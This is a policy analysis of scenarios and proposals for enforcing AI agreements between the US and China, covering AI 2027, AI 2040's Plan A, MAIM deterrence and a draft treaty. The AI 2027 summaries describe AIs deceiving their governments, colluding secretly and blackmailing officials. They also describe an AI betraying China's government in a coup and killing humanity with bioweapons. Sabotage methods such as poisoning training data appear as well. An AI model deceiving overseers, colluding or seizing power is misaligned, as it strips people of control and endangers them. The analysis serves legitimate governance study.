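The answer works less well when the two sides are unequal. Suppose the United States has r times China's computing power, and each country has replaced a share f of its chips. If the United States breaks the treaty, it commands r(1 − f) and faces 1 + rf. For equal countries and f = 0.3, that is 0.7 against 1.3, so the treaty works as intended. With a fivefold American advantage, it is 3.5 against 2.5, and the treaty-breaker still has the larger force. The United States loses its majority only when f passes (r − 1)/2r, which is 40 per cent in this case. Until then the treaty restrains only China, which would be outnumbered from the start if it broke the treaty. Computing power is only a rough measure of fighting strength, however, and replacing the most important chips first, as AI 2027 suggests, would shorten the danger.

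Inspection also has a more basic limit, because an inspector can confirm that a chip runs Consensus-1 but not what Consensus-1 will do. The public treaty, which AI 2027 calls a "decoy", gives both countries practically everything they want. The real agreement is between the AIs, and the same chips enforce it. AI 2027 explains that the method works once people know how to make a superintelligence follow written instructions, because they could then make it follow a treaty. China hasn't reached that point and relies on DeepCent-2 to tell it what it is installing, so its officials can check every chip honestly and still install the system used to overthrow them.

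### A hundred words on the coup

AI 2027 describes the path to world government in about 100 words. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread through China, and the government's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. The protests turn into a bloodless, drone-assisted coup that the AIs on both sides have been planning for years, and elections follow. Similar events happen elsewhere, and other conflicts fade or end in America's favour. Countries join a highly federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but is obviously under American control.

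The Chinese government's sudden collapse is believable given the story's premises. Saddam Hussein survived the uprisings of 1991 because enough of his men stayed loyal. A government that has handed much of its military, police and administrative work to a single AI has nobody else to rely on if that AI defects. But a new government still has to be set up, and AI 2027 doesn't say who commands the Chinese army the next morning, who runs the provinces, who decides which parties may stand for election, or what happens to the Communist Party's roughly 100 million members. In Iraq, Paul Bremer had to settle some of these matters in his first two orders, with disastrous results.

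AI 2027 also doesn't address what happens if Chinese voters elect a nationalist government that wants its own AI or refuses to join the world government. The record of governments installed from outside makes that a serious possibility. A possible reply is that AI would administer China and keep the peace, as it does in the scenario's United States. There, copies of Safer-4 work as officials and guide the country through mass unemployment, a superintelligent surveillance system mostly targets real crime, and the AI's skill at public relations softens dissent. But the scenario doesn't describe AI governing China this way, and whether machines could police a country whose government had just been replaced is a separate question.

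The United States also enters the public treaty knowing it is a decoy, because Safer-4 has told the White House everything. AI 2027 doesn't say whether the President orders the coup or lets it happen. Either way, any foreign government that learned of this would have good reason to doubt future American promises.

AI 2027 explains how China joins the world government more fully than how other countries do. Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures" in February 2028, and some European leaders call for their own AI effort, but the account of 2030 mentions neither. China's government falls because a powerful AI deep inside the state is willing to betray it. That would be hard to repeat in Russia, which is far behind in AI and has thousands of nuclear warheads. France and India are already democracies, so a democratic uprising can't explain why they join. Poor countries receive foreign aid and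 a basic income that ends poverty, which might persuade them. The scenario gives no reason for the rest to join, and it doesn't describe the world government's powers, its voting rules or whether members can leave.

Detection gets far more attention. The authors compare four ways to check an agreement on AI:

- Spies and satellites might miss a training run on a hidden server.
- Switching off every AI chip would be easiest to inspect. A secret cluster with 5 per cent of the old computing power could do research at only about 5 per cent of the old speed. But both countries would give up a great deal of useful computing.
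- A device in a sealed box with each chip could report what the chip was doing, if each country let the other help design the devices and supervise their installation.
- Reliable lie detectors would let each side simply question the other's officials, though politicians would resist them.

The table sets out how the scenario answers the six questions about rule after victory.

| Question | What the scenario specifies | What it leaves out |
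|---|---|---|
| What does the winner demand? | Both countries replace their AI chips with ones that run only Consensus-1 | Almost every other term of the public treaty |
| How does it detect breaches? | Tamper-evident chips, monitoring, and treaty-bound AI that hunts for hidden sites | How China could check the AI itself |
| How does it punish them? | The offender's own infrastructure fights it | Any smaller penalty |
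| What does the loser get? | DeepCent-2 gets a share of space; Beijing gets a treaty that fails to protect it | Terms for the fallen leaders and their supporters |
| Who administers the territory? | Elected leaders | Ministries, army, police, courts and provinces |
| What keeps it going? | Consensus-1 and American control of the strongest AI | Whether Americans can control the people who control the AI |

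### Ten to twenty people

AI 2027 addresses the last gap in the table in an appendix titled "So who rules the future?" By 2028 the Oversight Committee consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. It controls the AIs, which increasingly run the economy and the armed forces, so American control of the world government could mean control by at most 20 people.

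In AI 2027, the full committee has to approve changes to the AI's instructions, and every member can read the records of the others' conversations with it, so no member can easily get its help with a plot. The members support different candidates in the 2028 election, but they agree to give both parties the same access to AI, partly on principle and partly because someone might leak a decision to rig the vote. When voters ask the Vice President who controls the AIs, he refers vaguely to security experts and technocrats.

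AI 2027 argues that this can't last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee will then have to give way or use its AI to end democracy. Members who want to share power could go to the press or to Congress. If the committee were divided, neither faction could use the AIs against the other, so Congress would have real influence. Control might then pass to Congress and in time to the public. But some members might have no scruples about keeping power, and others might fear that an honest superintelligence would uncover their past crimes. Their AI could also offer them a nearly riskless way to stay in charge, which the appendix compares to the bloodless coup in China.

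AI 2027 calls both outcomes plausible and gives no odds. It says the members would probably have fought out the main struggle in 2028, so insiders would know who had won by the time of the Chinese coup, even if the public didn't. A new government in Beijing could therefore join a federation without knowing whether American voters had any say in running it.

### An ending without subjects

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which secretly builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China falls three months behind. Its leader understands that the United States might soon be able to replace his government, and his safety experts have frightened him, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's managers see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees.

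DeepCent-2 works out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gets permission to build factories and robots. In 2029 the AIs offer peace. Both countries replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposedly programmed to want America and China to flourish, and international monitors watch the Americans change their chips. But Consensus-1 shares the goals of the two disloyal AIs that made it. The treaty procedure is much the same as in the slowdown ending, except that there only China's government is betrayed by its own AI, and here both governments are.

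Consensus-1 rules for a while, and AI 2027 explains its methods better than it explains American rule abroad. Agent-5 had prepared for this by giving officials excellent advice, trading favours among them and blackmailing someone only when it was sure of not being caught. Politicians and managers keep their jobs but only appear to be in charge. Almost everyone else lives on a luxurious basic income, with entertainment too good to resist. Most people don't want to rebel, and the AI already controls the institutions they might use to do so.

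Consensus-1 needs people's cooperation only while they are still useful or dangerous. By 2030 robots have filled the industrial zones and large parts of the ocean, and people are in the way. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. The six questions don't matter here because Consensus-1 does not want to rule people. Since the ending is about AI that escapes human control, it offers no evidence that people with obedient AI could govern a defeated country.

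### A forecast that its authors don't recommend

AI 2027 says in two appendices that it doesn't endorse its slowdown ending. The race ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible. The slowdown ending was then written to show the most likely way that humans might stay in control from the same starting point. The appendices agree with the committee's decision to slow down but disagree with many of its later decisions. They describe the result as muddling through with luck, hard technical work and good people winning power struggles. They also say that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and invite the companies to write out their own version.

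This answers the charge that AI 2027 favors an American world government. It doesn't answer the complaint that the last steps are explained too little, because a forecast needs a likely cause for each event, whether or not its writers approve of the event. In partial reply, AI 2027 compares predicting the strategy of an AI smarter than any human to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, and says it is concrete anyway to give readers something to dispute. By that standard, it could have been more concrete about the coup. It describes the replacement of the chips in detail, even though a superintelligence would design that too.

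The story also depends on the unusual combination of a loyal American AI and a disloyal Chinese one. If both were loyal, DeepCent-2 would have no reason to betray Beijing, and two hostile governments would each have a superintelligent adviser. If neither were loyal, the race ending would follow. AI 2027 attributes the difference to OpenBrain sacrificing its lead and recruiting hundreds of safety researchers, while DeepCent has less expertise and takes a shortcut. It acknowledges that its account of how quickly OpenBrain solves the technical problem is optimistic.

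Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that AI 2027 correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. This supports the authors' judgement about technology, but it is little evidence for what they predict about coups or federations. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises their judgement about politics. Its writer argues that they expect Chinese leaders to come to see AI as they do, and he considers AI 2027's predictions based on this assumption worse than his own.

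### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that it does recommend. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes its call for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries advance slowly and openly. Since neither country wins, neither has to rule a defeated rival, but each still has to make the other comply.

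Alexander, who wrote parts of Plan A but isn't one of its listed authors, explains the deal in three steps. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. Then they trace existing chips through sales records and the enormous power consumption of large data centres. Finally, they move the chips to licensed data centres, or "whitesites", where each country's auditors can see what the other is doing. He expects the monitoring equipment to take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and say the price of each new data centre would rise by perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent.

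The authors estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of all chips. They assume that each country hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses it to build the most dangerous AI it can, and they calculate that these hidden projects would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, a government can tolerate some cheating because it knows roughly how much the cheating can achieve. This improves on the inspections in Iraq, where the winners treated every gap in the records as a sign of guilt.

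The authors think China would agree because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie, and the United States would agree because it fears losing control of AI and can't slow down alone. The two would raise the permitted level of AI ability together until the mid-2030s, pause when AIs were about as good as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. The plan also limits each economy to one doubling a year and keeps the fastest-growing industries in zones that both sides monitor. If America's economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise about ninefold in ten years, giving China a new reason to fear conquest.

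Kokotajlo compares the arrangement with the US-Soviet alliance in the Second World War. The two governments didn't trust each other, and the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project, but their officials stayed in constant contact because they had a war to win. He imagines hundreds of Chinese and American officials working together like this. The wartime alliance broke down soon after the common enemy was beaten, and this cooperation could end the same way.

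A Chinese government that doubted the danger would have much less reason to join. *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates that the United States leads in AI models by about eight months, while China leads in batteries, drones, industrial robots, power plants and much else. China's leaders might not believe that an eight-month lag could ruin them, and they might be right. In a reply under the essay, one of the plan's authors concedes that this would significantly weaken China's motive, but adds that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement also doubts that the United States would pursue a deal. He thinks politicians seldom connect AI policy with China, and that a president under pressure from angry voters would be more likely to take over the AI companies.

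### Who would punish a breach?

Plan A's penalty for cheating is as drastic as the one in AI 2027. Plan A calls it mutually assured compute destruction, and Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes how it would work. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and American chips would stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China's data centres would be in Canada and would depend on American messages. If either country caught the other breaking the deal, it would stop sending messages and destroy the other's data centres, and the other would do the same in return.

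The penalty has to be severe because the plan makes cheating more dangerous each year. It holds back software but lets the number of chips grow, which Forethought compares to piling dry tinder in a city while a fire burns outside the gates. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much AI computing power as in 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times. By the plan's estimate, each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 (5² = 25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴ = 625 times faster).

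A country would then have days or hours to notice a breach and respond. The offender might have disabled the shutdown devices, copied its AI to another site or sent troops to defend its data centres. To prevent that, Forethought suggests that the United States should keep its armed forces away from its own data centres and the surrounding area. Enforcement would be harder with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach, and the United States would depend on China, its main rival, to punish a European breach.

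Forethought worries most that a government would detect a breach and decide not to punish it. Punishment would mean attacking the side that cheated, and the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would deter this attack too. If the United States cheated, China could not destroy the American data centres without losing its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, and by the late 2030s these would be most of the physical economy.

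Punishing an American breach would leave China weaker relative to the United States. In the scenario, China has 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2040 and the United States has 35. Both also keep older chips in storage, where the penalty would not destroy them. China has 8 per cent of these and the United States has 80, roughly their shares before the deal. China would therefore go from having more than half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth. It would accept this only if it was convinced that an intelligence explosion might kill everyone. Kokotajlo intends the destruction to return both countries to where they started, so that no one gains from the deal's collapse, but China would want to avoid a return to the old balance.

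In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that vulnerable data centres would invite attack. Nuclear submarines make deterrence stable because they can survive a first strike and hit back. Data centres in Mongolia would be valuable and exposed, so in a crisis or a false alarm each government would be tempted to seize or destroy the other's before it lost the chance. He adds that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations, although both have governments with their own interests.

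*Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the plan shows each country what the other is doing but has no procedure for deciding what is allowed. In a passage the essay quotes, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AIs to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators consider it safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The dispute reaches the President and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The critic asks why either country would make its economy so vulnerable to the other without first agreeing on a way to settle such disputes. The start of a dangerous training run might also be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because the sign of it could be a disagreement among experts.

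The authors reply that they debated how much structure to add and would welcome a better design. They argue that openness and a credible penalty already improve on a secret race, which is probably true if governments stay frightened of AI. But while openness lets a government see that its rival is complying, it doesn't give that government a reason to keep complying itself once its leaders change or a forbidden technique looks profitable. Resolution 687 had the opposite weakness, since its rules were precise but inspectors couldn't establish that Iraq had met them.

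A government could also use the monitoring to rule at home. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, Plan A limits consumer AI with guaranteed privacy to the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and computing without that guarantee to the equivalent of 100 billion. If nearly all business and politics runs through AI, a government with access to the chips without guaranteed privacy could watch almost everything. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander rejects the comparison with a police state, arguing that the rules exist to track chips. The team behind Plan A says it would still work with far more private computing. A commenter replies that the two governments would have every reason to agree on the version without privacy, and that no foreign inspector would object.

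### Giving enforcement to the machines

Forethought suggests that, as the number of chips grew, the two countries could program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detected a breach, without human approval. That would make the threat believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Its other proposal is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly, which would keep the danger from growing. But software is easier to steal and may produce AIs whose reasoning people can't read.

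The plan also calls for AI to take over enforcement eventually, on the expectation that any agreement between governments will decay. Alexander's examples are the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, the last of which expired in 2026, and the 2015 agreement with Iran, which the United States left within a few years. Around 2040, once researchers were certain they could trust their AIs, the United States and China would hand over what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still set policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to fire them for someone attempting a coup.

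That resembles Consensus-1, except that both governments would have had a decade to examine the AI before obeying it. If the research failed, the plan would let the pause continue indefinitely, but each extra year would give hidden projects more time and the agreement more chances to collapse. In a discussion of the plan, one author accepted that Plan S, a much longer shutdown of AI development, might be even better.

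Kokotajlo doesn't expect humanity to solve these problems in time. Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. That works out to a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

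## Do defence institutes and deterrence strategists plan for the aftermath?

Defence writers explain less than AI 2027 about what would follow an AI victory, mainly because most of them are working on earlier problems. Some want to reach AGI first, some to withstand a rival's breakthrough, and others to keep anyone from gaining a monopoly. They are often more careful than the forecasters about whether a decisive weapon would appear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks no country should try to win, gives the fullest list of questions about using and keeping a victory.

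### Calls to get there first

Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, argued in "Innovation Power" (*Foreign Affairs*, early 2023) that the contest between the United States and China would depend on which country was better at inventing and adopting new technology. The essay discusses AGI only briefly. Schmidt thought AGI was years or perhaps decades away, but he expected the first country to build it to gain a massive advantage, because AGI could help build better AGI and speed up every other science. He compared this advantage to the few years of American nuclear superiority in the late 1940s.

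That comparison is a reason to doubt that a monopoly would produce obedience. While only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Schmidt recommends staying ahead through research funding, skilled immigration, chip factories and work with allies, but he doesn't discuss what the United States should demand from a country it has overtaken.

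Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* says Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape a new consensus in Washington, which includes the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will probably win. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It proposed long-term contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The recommendation does not name any weapon that AGI would produce or cover what the government should do once it has AGI. During the original Manhattan Project, the government did set up a committee to advise on using the bomb and on controlling atomic energy after the war, but only in May 1945, two months before the first test.

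### RAND's doubts about a decisive weapon

In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might produce a decisive "wonder weapon". His testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), drew on a paper he had written with his colleague Joel Predd. His example was a cyberattack that would stop the enemy from striking back in cyberspace. That would be a great advantage in a war, but the enemy would still have its army and perhaps its nuclear weapons.

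Mitre also told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. If AGI follows that pattern, a country would gain superiority over years, as it reorganised its forces, and its rival would have time to copy, bargain or rearm. Mitre wanted the government to prepare for surprises, and his examples in his video summary are losing control of an AI and China getting ahead. They don't include an American breakthrough, which would also need planning for because officials would have to decide quickly what to ask of China.

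*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, another 2025 RAND report, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes several possible futures and does not predict that one country will get a decisive weapon. In "The Corked Bottle", a future RAND summarised in its newsletter, the world halts AGI development by multiple actors after a large-scale AI malfunction. Nobody wins in that future, but the halt would still have to be enforced, because a government could secretly restart its programme once memories of the accident had faded.

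James Fearon, whose model explains why a declining power may attack early, doubts that AGI would overturn nuclear deterrence. In a chapter for RAND's collection on the AGI race, he argues that AGI would not give any country either a reliable first strike or a perfect defence against a well-prepared nuclear power. An attacker could never test its plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its forces unpredictably, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. So even a country with an enormous lead in wealth and conventional arms couldn't safely invade such a power.

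If Fearon is right, the United States could not occupy China or take away its nuclear weapons by force, so a plan for ruling it would be pointless. Washington would have to bargain, as it did with Moscow. He assumes that defenders would see the danger in time, but nobody can rule out a method of attack that only a superintelligence would discover. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist writing in the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government might attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

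RAND also runs exercises called "Day After AGI", but they are set at the start of a crisis. According to Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, each exercise presents players with an acute threat to American security that is also a sign of progress toward more advanced AI. A second RAND report explains that the players act as senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response. RAND could extend this format to the aftermath with little change. Players who had decided to disable a Chinese data centre could return the next morning to decide what China must do to avoid another attack, and what the United States would offer in return.

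More recent proposals also concentrate on the competition. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States need not stake its security on developing AGI first. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. It also wants the United States to offer other countries AGI that is compatible with democracy without unnecessarily limiting their choices. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, plan for a world that still has several competing powers, and call for a global security architecture that would keep them stable enough to prepare for advanced AI.

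### Deterrence by sabotage

By March 2025 Schmidt was arguing against a government-run race for AGI, Fortune (2025) reported. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. The paper proposes instead that states deter one another from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close.

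Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang distinguish two levels of superiority that a state might reach. A state with "subnuclear dominance" might have much better drones, or a cyberweapon that could wreck a rival's infrastructure, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could remove that deterrent too, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a missile defence that worked. They write that a monopoly would leave rivals "subject to its will", and that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government unshakable, but they don't explain how the dominant state would govern the countries it had beaten. Like Aschenbrenner, they move directly from the power to defeat a country to the power to control it. They compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although the Spaniards relied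 heavily on local allies.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues against an American Manhattan Project on the grounds that China would not "sit idle waiting to accept the US's dictates". Satellites could see the facility and missiles could hit it. The paper says the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's stated goal is a strategic monopoly, and it imagines a desert compound full of researchers, many of them Chinese nationals. The Commission's recommendation mentions neither the monopoly nor the compound, but a rival might well read the same intentions into it.

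Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state that feared a rival's project could respond in steps:

1. It spies on the developers through their phones, messages and offices.
2. It sabotages the project covertly. For example, a bribed or blackmailed employee tampers with the training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished AI disappoints.
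3. It attacks openly by computer, disabling the data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. It bombs the data centre or its power supply.
5. It threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

They think bombing would probably be unnecessary, and they argue that MAIM already exists because nobody can protect a large AI project from all these methods. Building a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Enemies could sabotage it during construction, and its owner would struggle to enlarge it later.

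"Superintelligence Strategy" seeks above all to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do all the research needed to build their successors. In its example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. The paper argues that a developer who did this at full speed would probably lose control, so a rival would have reason to intervene even if it did not fear conquest.

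MAIM appeals partly because sabotage is brute force in Schelling's sense and needs no cooperation from the target. The penalties can also vary in severity. A state can ruin one training run without starting a war and do so again the next year, whereas AI 2040: Plan A would punish a breach by destroying the offender's data centres.

### Unclear red lines and hidden projects

The threat works only if governments know what would trigger it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the research agenda that Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three requirements for a red line: it must correspond to something dangerous, rivals must be able to see when someone crosses it, and each side must have told the other where it is. One candidate red line is training an AI with a specified level of skill in cyberattacks, but a company could deny that its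 model had that skill, or discover it only after training.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose drawing attention to intelligence recursion and having governments state in advance how they would respond at each step. This helps with the most extreme project, but AI companies will probably reach full automation gradually. If AIs do 60 per cent of the research one year and 80 per cent the next, a rival may never see a clear moment to act. It would have to choose between attacking too soon and waiting until the AI was strong enough to protect itself.

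Even a clear limit is little use if nobody notices a breach in time. Barnett and Scher argue that states must detect and stop a forbidden project before it can secretly exceed the permitted level of ability. At ten times the normal speed, a year of progress takes about five weeks, so an inspector who visited every three months could miss all of it. Rivals would probably notice a giant new training run but might miss a small amount of extra training on an existing AI.

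*Superintelligence Strategy* replies that spying is easy and that the threat of sabotage would push states to accept inspections. AI inspectors could check a facility's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous model, without exposing commercial or military secrets. That might resolve the conflict between inspection and secrecy that made Iraq so reluctant to open its sites. But both governments would first have to trust the inspector, and in *AI 2027* China's leaders lose power because they trusted an AI to check another AI.

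MAIM also requires AI projects to have security weak enough for foreign governments to break through. Barnett and Scher point out that it would still have to keep out terrorists and criminals. A suitable level may exist today, because a government's spies can do much more than a terrorist group. AI could change this by giving small groups the skills of an intelligence agency, or by strengthening a project's defences until even governments could not get in.

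### Escalation

*Against racing to AGI (2025)* argues that if AI projects learned to resist hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would become dangerously unstable. Barnett and Scher similarly argue that each attack reveals a method, the target fixes the weakness, and the attacker may eventually run out of methods short of bombing. They also doubt that leaders would bomb a data centre in peacetime, because this would go far beyond anything in current relations between the United States and China.

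Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reply that states should develop more ways to carry out cyberattacks, put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. Their model for such an agreement is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable. The treaty shows that rivals can agree to remain exposed, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted the defences.

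Proponents of covert sabotage recommend it partly because training often fails for ordinary reasons, so the victim may not realise that anyone has attacked. This lowers the risk of retaliation, but an attack that looks like a software fault doesn't deter the victim, who will repair the fault and try again. If the attacker reveals what it did, the victim understands the threat but may feel obliged to respond. Karl Mueller notes that secrecy also weakens the defender's ability to deter sabotage, because it can't threaten retaliation effectively if it won't know whom to punish.

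MAIM could also be enforced too often. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that a state should expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. Suppose four governments can disable a project, and each has a 5 per cent chance in any year of wrongly concluding that it must. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent a year and 64 per cent over five years. Better inspections would reduce this risk, but each additional state capable of sabotage would increase it.

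### Who enforces restraint, and for how long?

Under MAIM, the great powers police one another without any of them governing. This avoids the problem of ruling a defeated country, but enforcement has no end date. Each government has to keep finding new ways into its rivals' data centres and remain willing to use them after elections, economic crises and years of quiet. France dropped out of the no-fly-zone patrols over Iraq within a few years, although Iraq was a far weaker opponent than China or the United States.

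Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't want the standoff to last for decades. They expect states that want better AI to accept more openness in return for protection from sabotage, and they suggest joint off-switches that would let several powers stop a project together. In time the powers could supervise a slower route to superintelligence and negotiate how to share the benefits. The threat of sabotage may lead governments to negotiate, but they would still have to agree on who could use the off-switches, what evidence would justify it and whether one country could veto it.

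*Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. The delay would be useful if governments used it to work on safety. Barnett and Scher are less hopeful, because the United States and China could give up on dominating each other and still rush to build superintelligence for the money. Neither would then have a military reason to sabotage the other, and both could lose control of what they built.

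In RAND's collection, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a different enforcer, a cartel of leading states and companies. They argue that ordinary arms control doesn't suit AI because civilian and military systems are often the same and inspectors would have to look deep into both. The cartel would make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks that others could check. Governments could pay higher prices to companies that complied, and those that refused could lose access to valuable markets.

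Members of a cartel could impose such commercial penalties repeatedly without risking a war, so they suit small breaches. But the standards would only help others recognise military AI. They would not limit its power, so a country could label every military system correctly and still build enough to gain overmatch.

### If the United States won

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* comes closest to asking how a victor would use its power. One of its four scenarios is a "US National Project", which Barnett and Scher base on Aschenbrenner and Amodei. The American government takes control of AI development at home, holds other countries back and builds AI far smarter than human experts. It then seeks a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control AI development worldwide, perhaps also imposing American values. Barnett and Scher consider this unacceptably dangerous. They rate the risks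 of war, losing control of AI and permanent bad government as high, and the risk of misuse by outsiders such as terrorists as low.

They list seven ways the project could fail, and two of them could occur even if the United States had built a superintelligence it could control. The AI might not defeat nuclear deterrence, or the technology needed to secure the world might be impossible. Alternatively, the government might have the means but find them too invasive to be politically acceptable, or hold back because it feared abuses of power. A faction might also use the AI to seize power for itself. The forecasters discuss the seizure of power at length but say much less about a winner that could control other countries and decides it can't justify doing so.

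Under the heading "How does the project end?", Barnett and Scher ask:

- Would it be enough to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons and AI, and how could those countries retaliate?
- Could the United States gain control without violence, for example by demonstrating its strength, promising to share the benefits and not to attack, or convincing others that AI is dangerous?
- Could propaganda and manipulation achieve control instead of weapons?
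- What does the history of strong countries bullying weaker ones suggest?
- How would the global order change, and what would the final arrangement look like?
- How could the world escape both a continuing risk of extinction and permanent authoritarian rule?
- How little could the winner intervene in other countries and still keep the world stable? Their example of an intervention is surveillance by AI.

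The document is a research agenda with about 400 questions, so it is reasonable that it leaves these unanswered. The last question comes closest to a plan for rule, because a winner that wanted only to prevent dangerous AI might need far less control than one that wanted to spread democracy. But Barnett and Scher add that a successful project could leave that question to future superintelligent AIs. The United States would then have to win before it knew how much control over other countries it would need, and it couldn't tell China in advance what surrender would involve.

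The list also covers the daily work of enforcement only in general terms. It omits who would inspect a laboratory in Shenzhen, what the penalty would be for a late report, and which local officials would carry out American instructions. AI 2027 is more specific on some of these points, describing, for example, chips that enforce a treaty themselves. Barnett and Scher ask the broader political questions that AI 2027 leaves out of its account of the world government, above all how little interference would be enough.

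### A treaty with two enforcers

In November 2025 the same institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that is much more specific about inspection and punishment. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades. They argue that it has to be worldwide because an American pause alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

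The treaty would ban training an AI with more than 10²⁴ calculations in total, and would require approval and monitoring for training that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so even repeating its training would be illegal. Because algorithms keep improving, the treaty would also ban research that led towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect.

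Intelligence agencies and police would find the world's AI chips through sales records, power consumption, insider tips and inspections of suspicious sites, then monitor how the owners used them. Interviews and whistleblower protections would help enforce the ban on research, which is much harder to detect than a data centre. A technical body would coordinate this work, but the United States and China could also check each other independently. They would then not have to trust a common inspectorate, which was one of the obstacles in AI 2027's failed negotiations.

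The penalties escalate from sanctions, visa bans and limits on chip exports to disrupting a forbidden project. An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. These arrangements could work against a small country, which would face both great powers. They would work less well against either of those two, because the council could hardly condemn a member that made up half of it. The other member could leave, restart its own programme or sabotage the offender's. The treaty would therefore still rely on something like MAIM for the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

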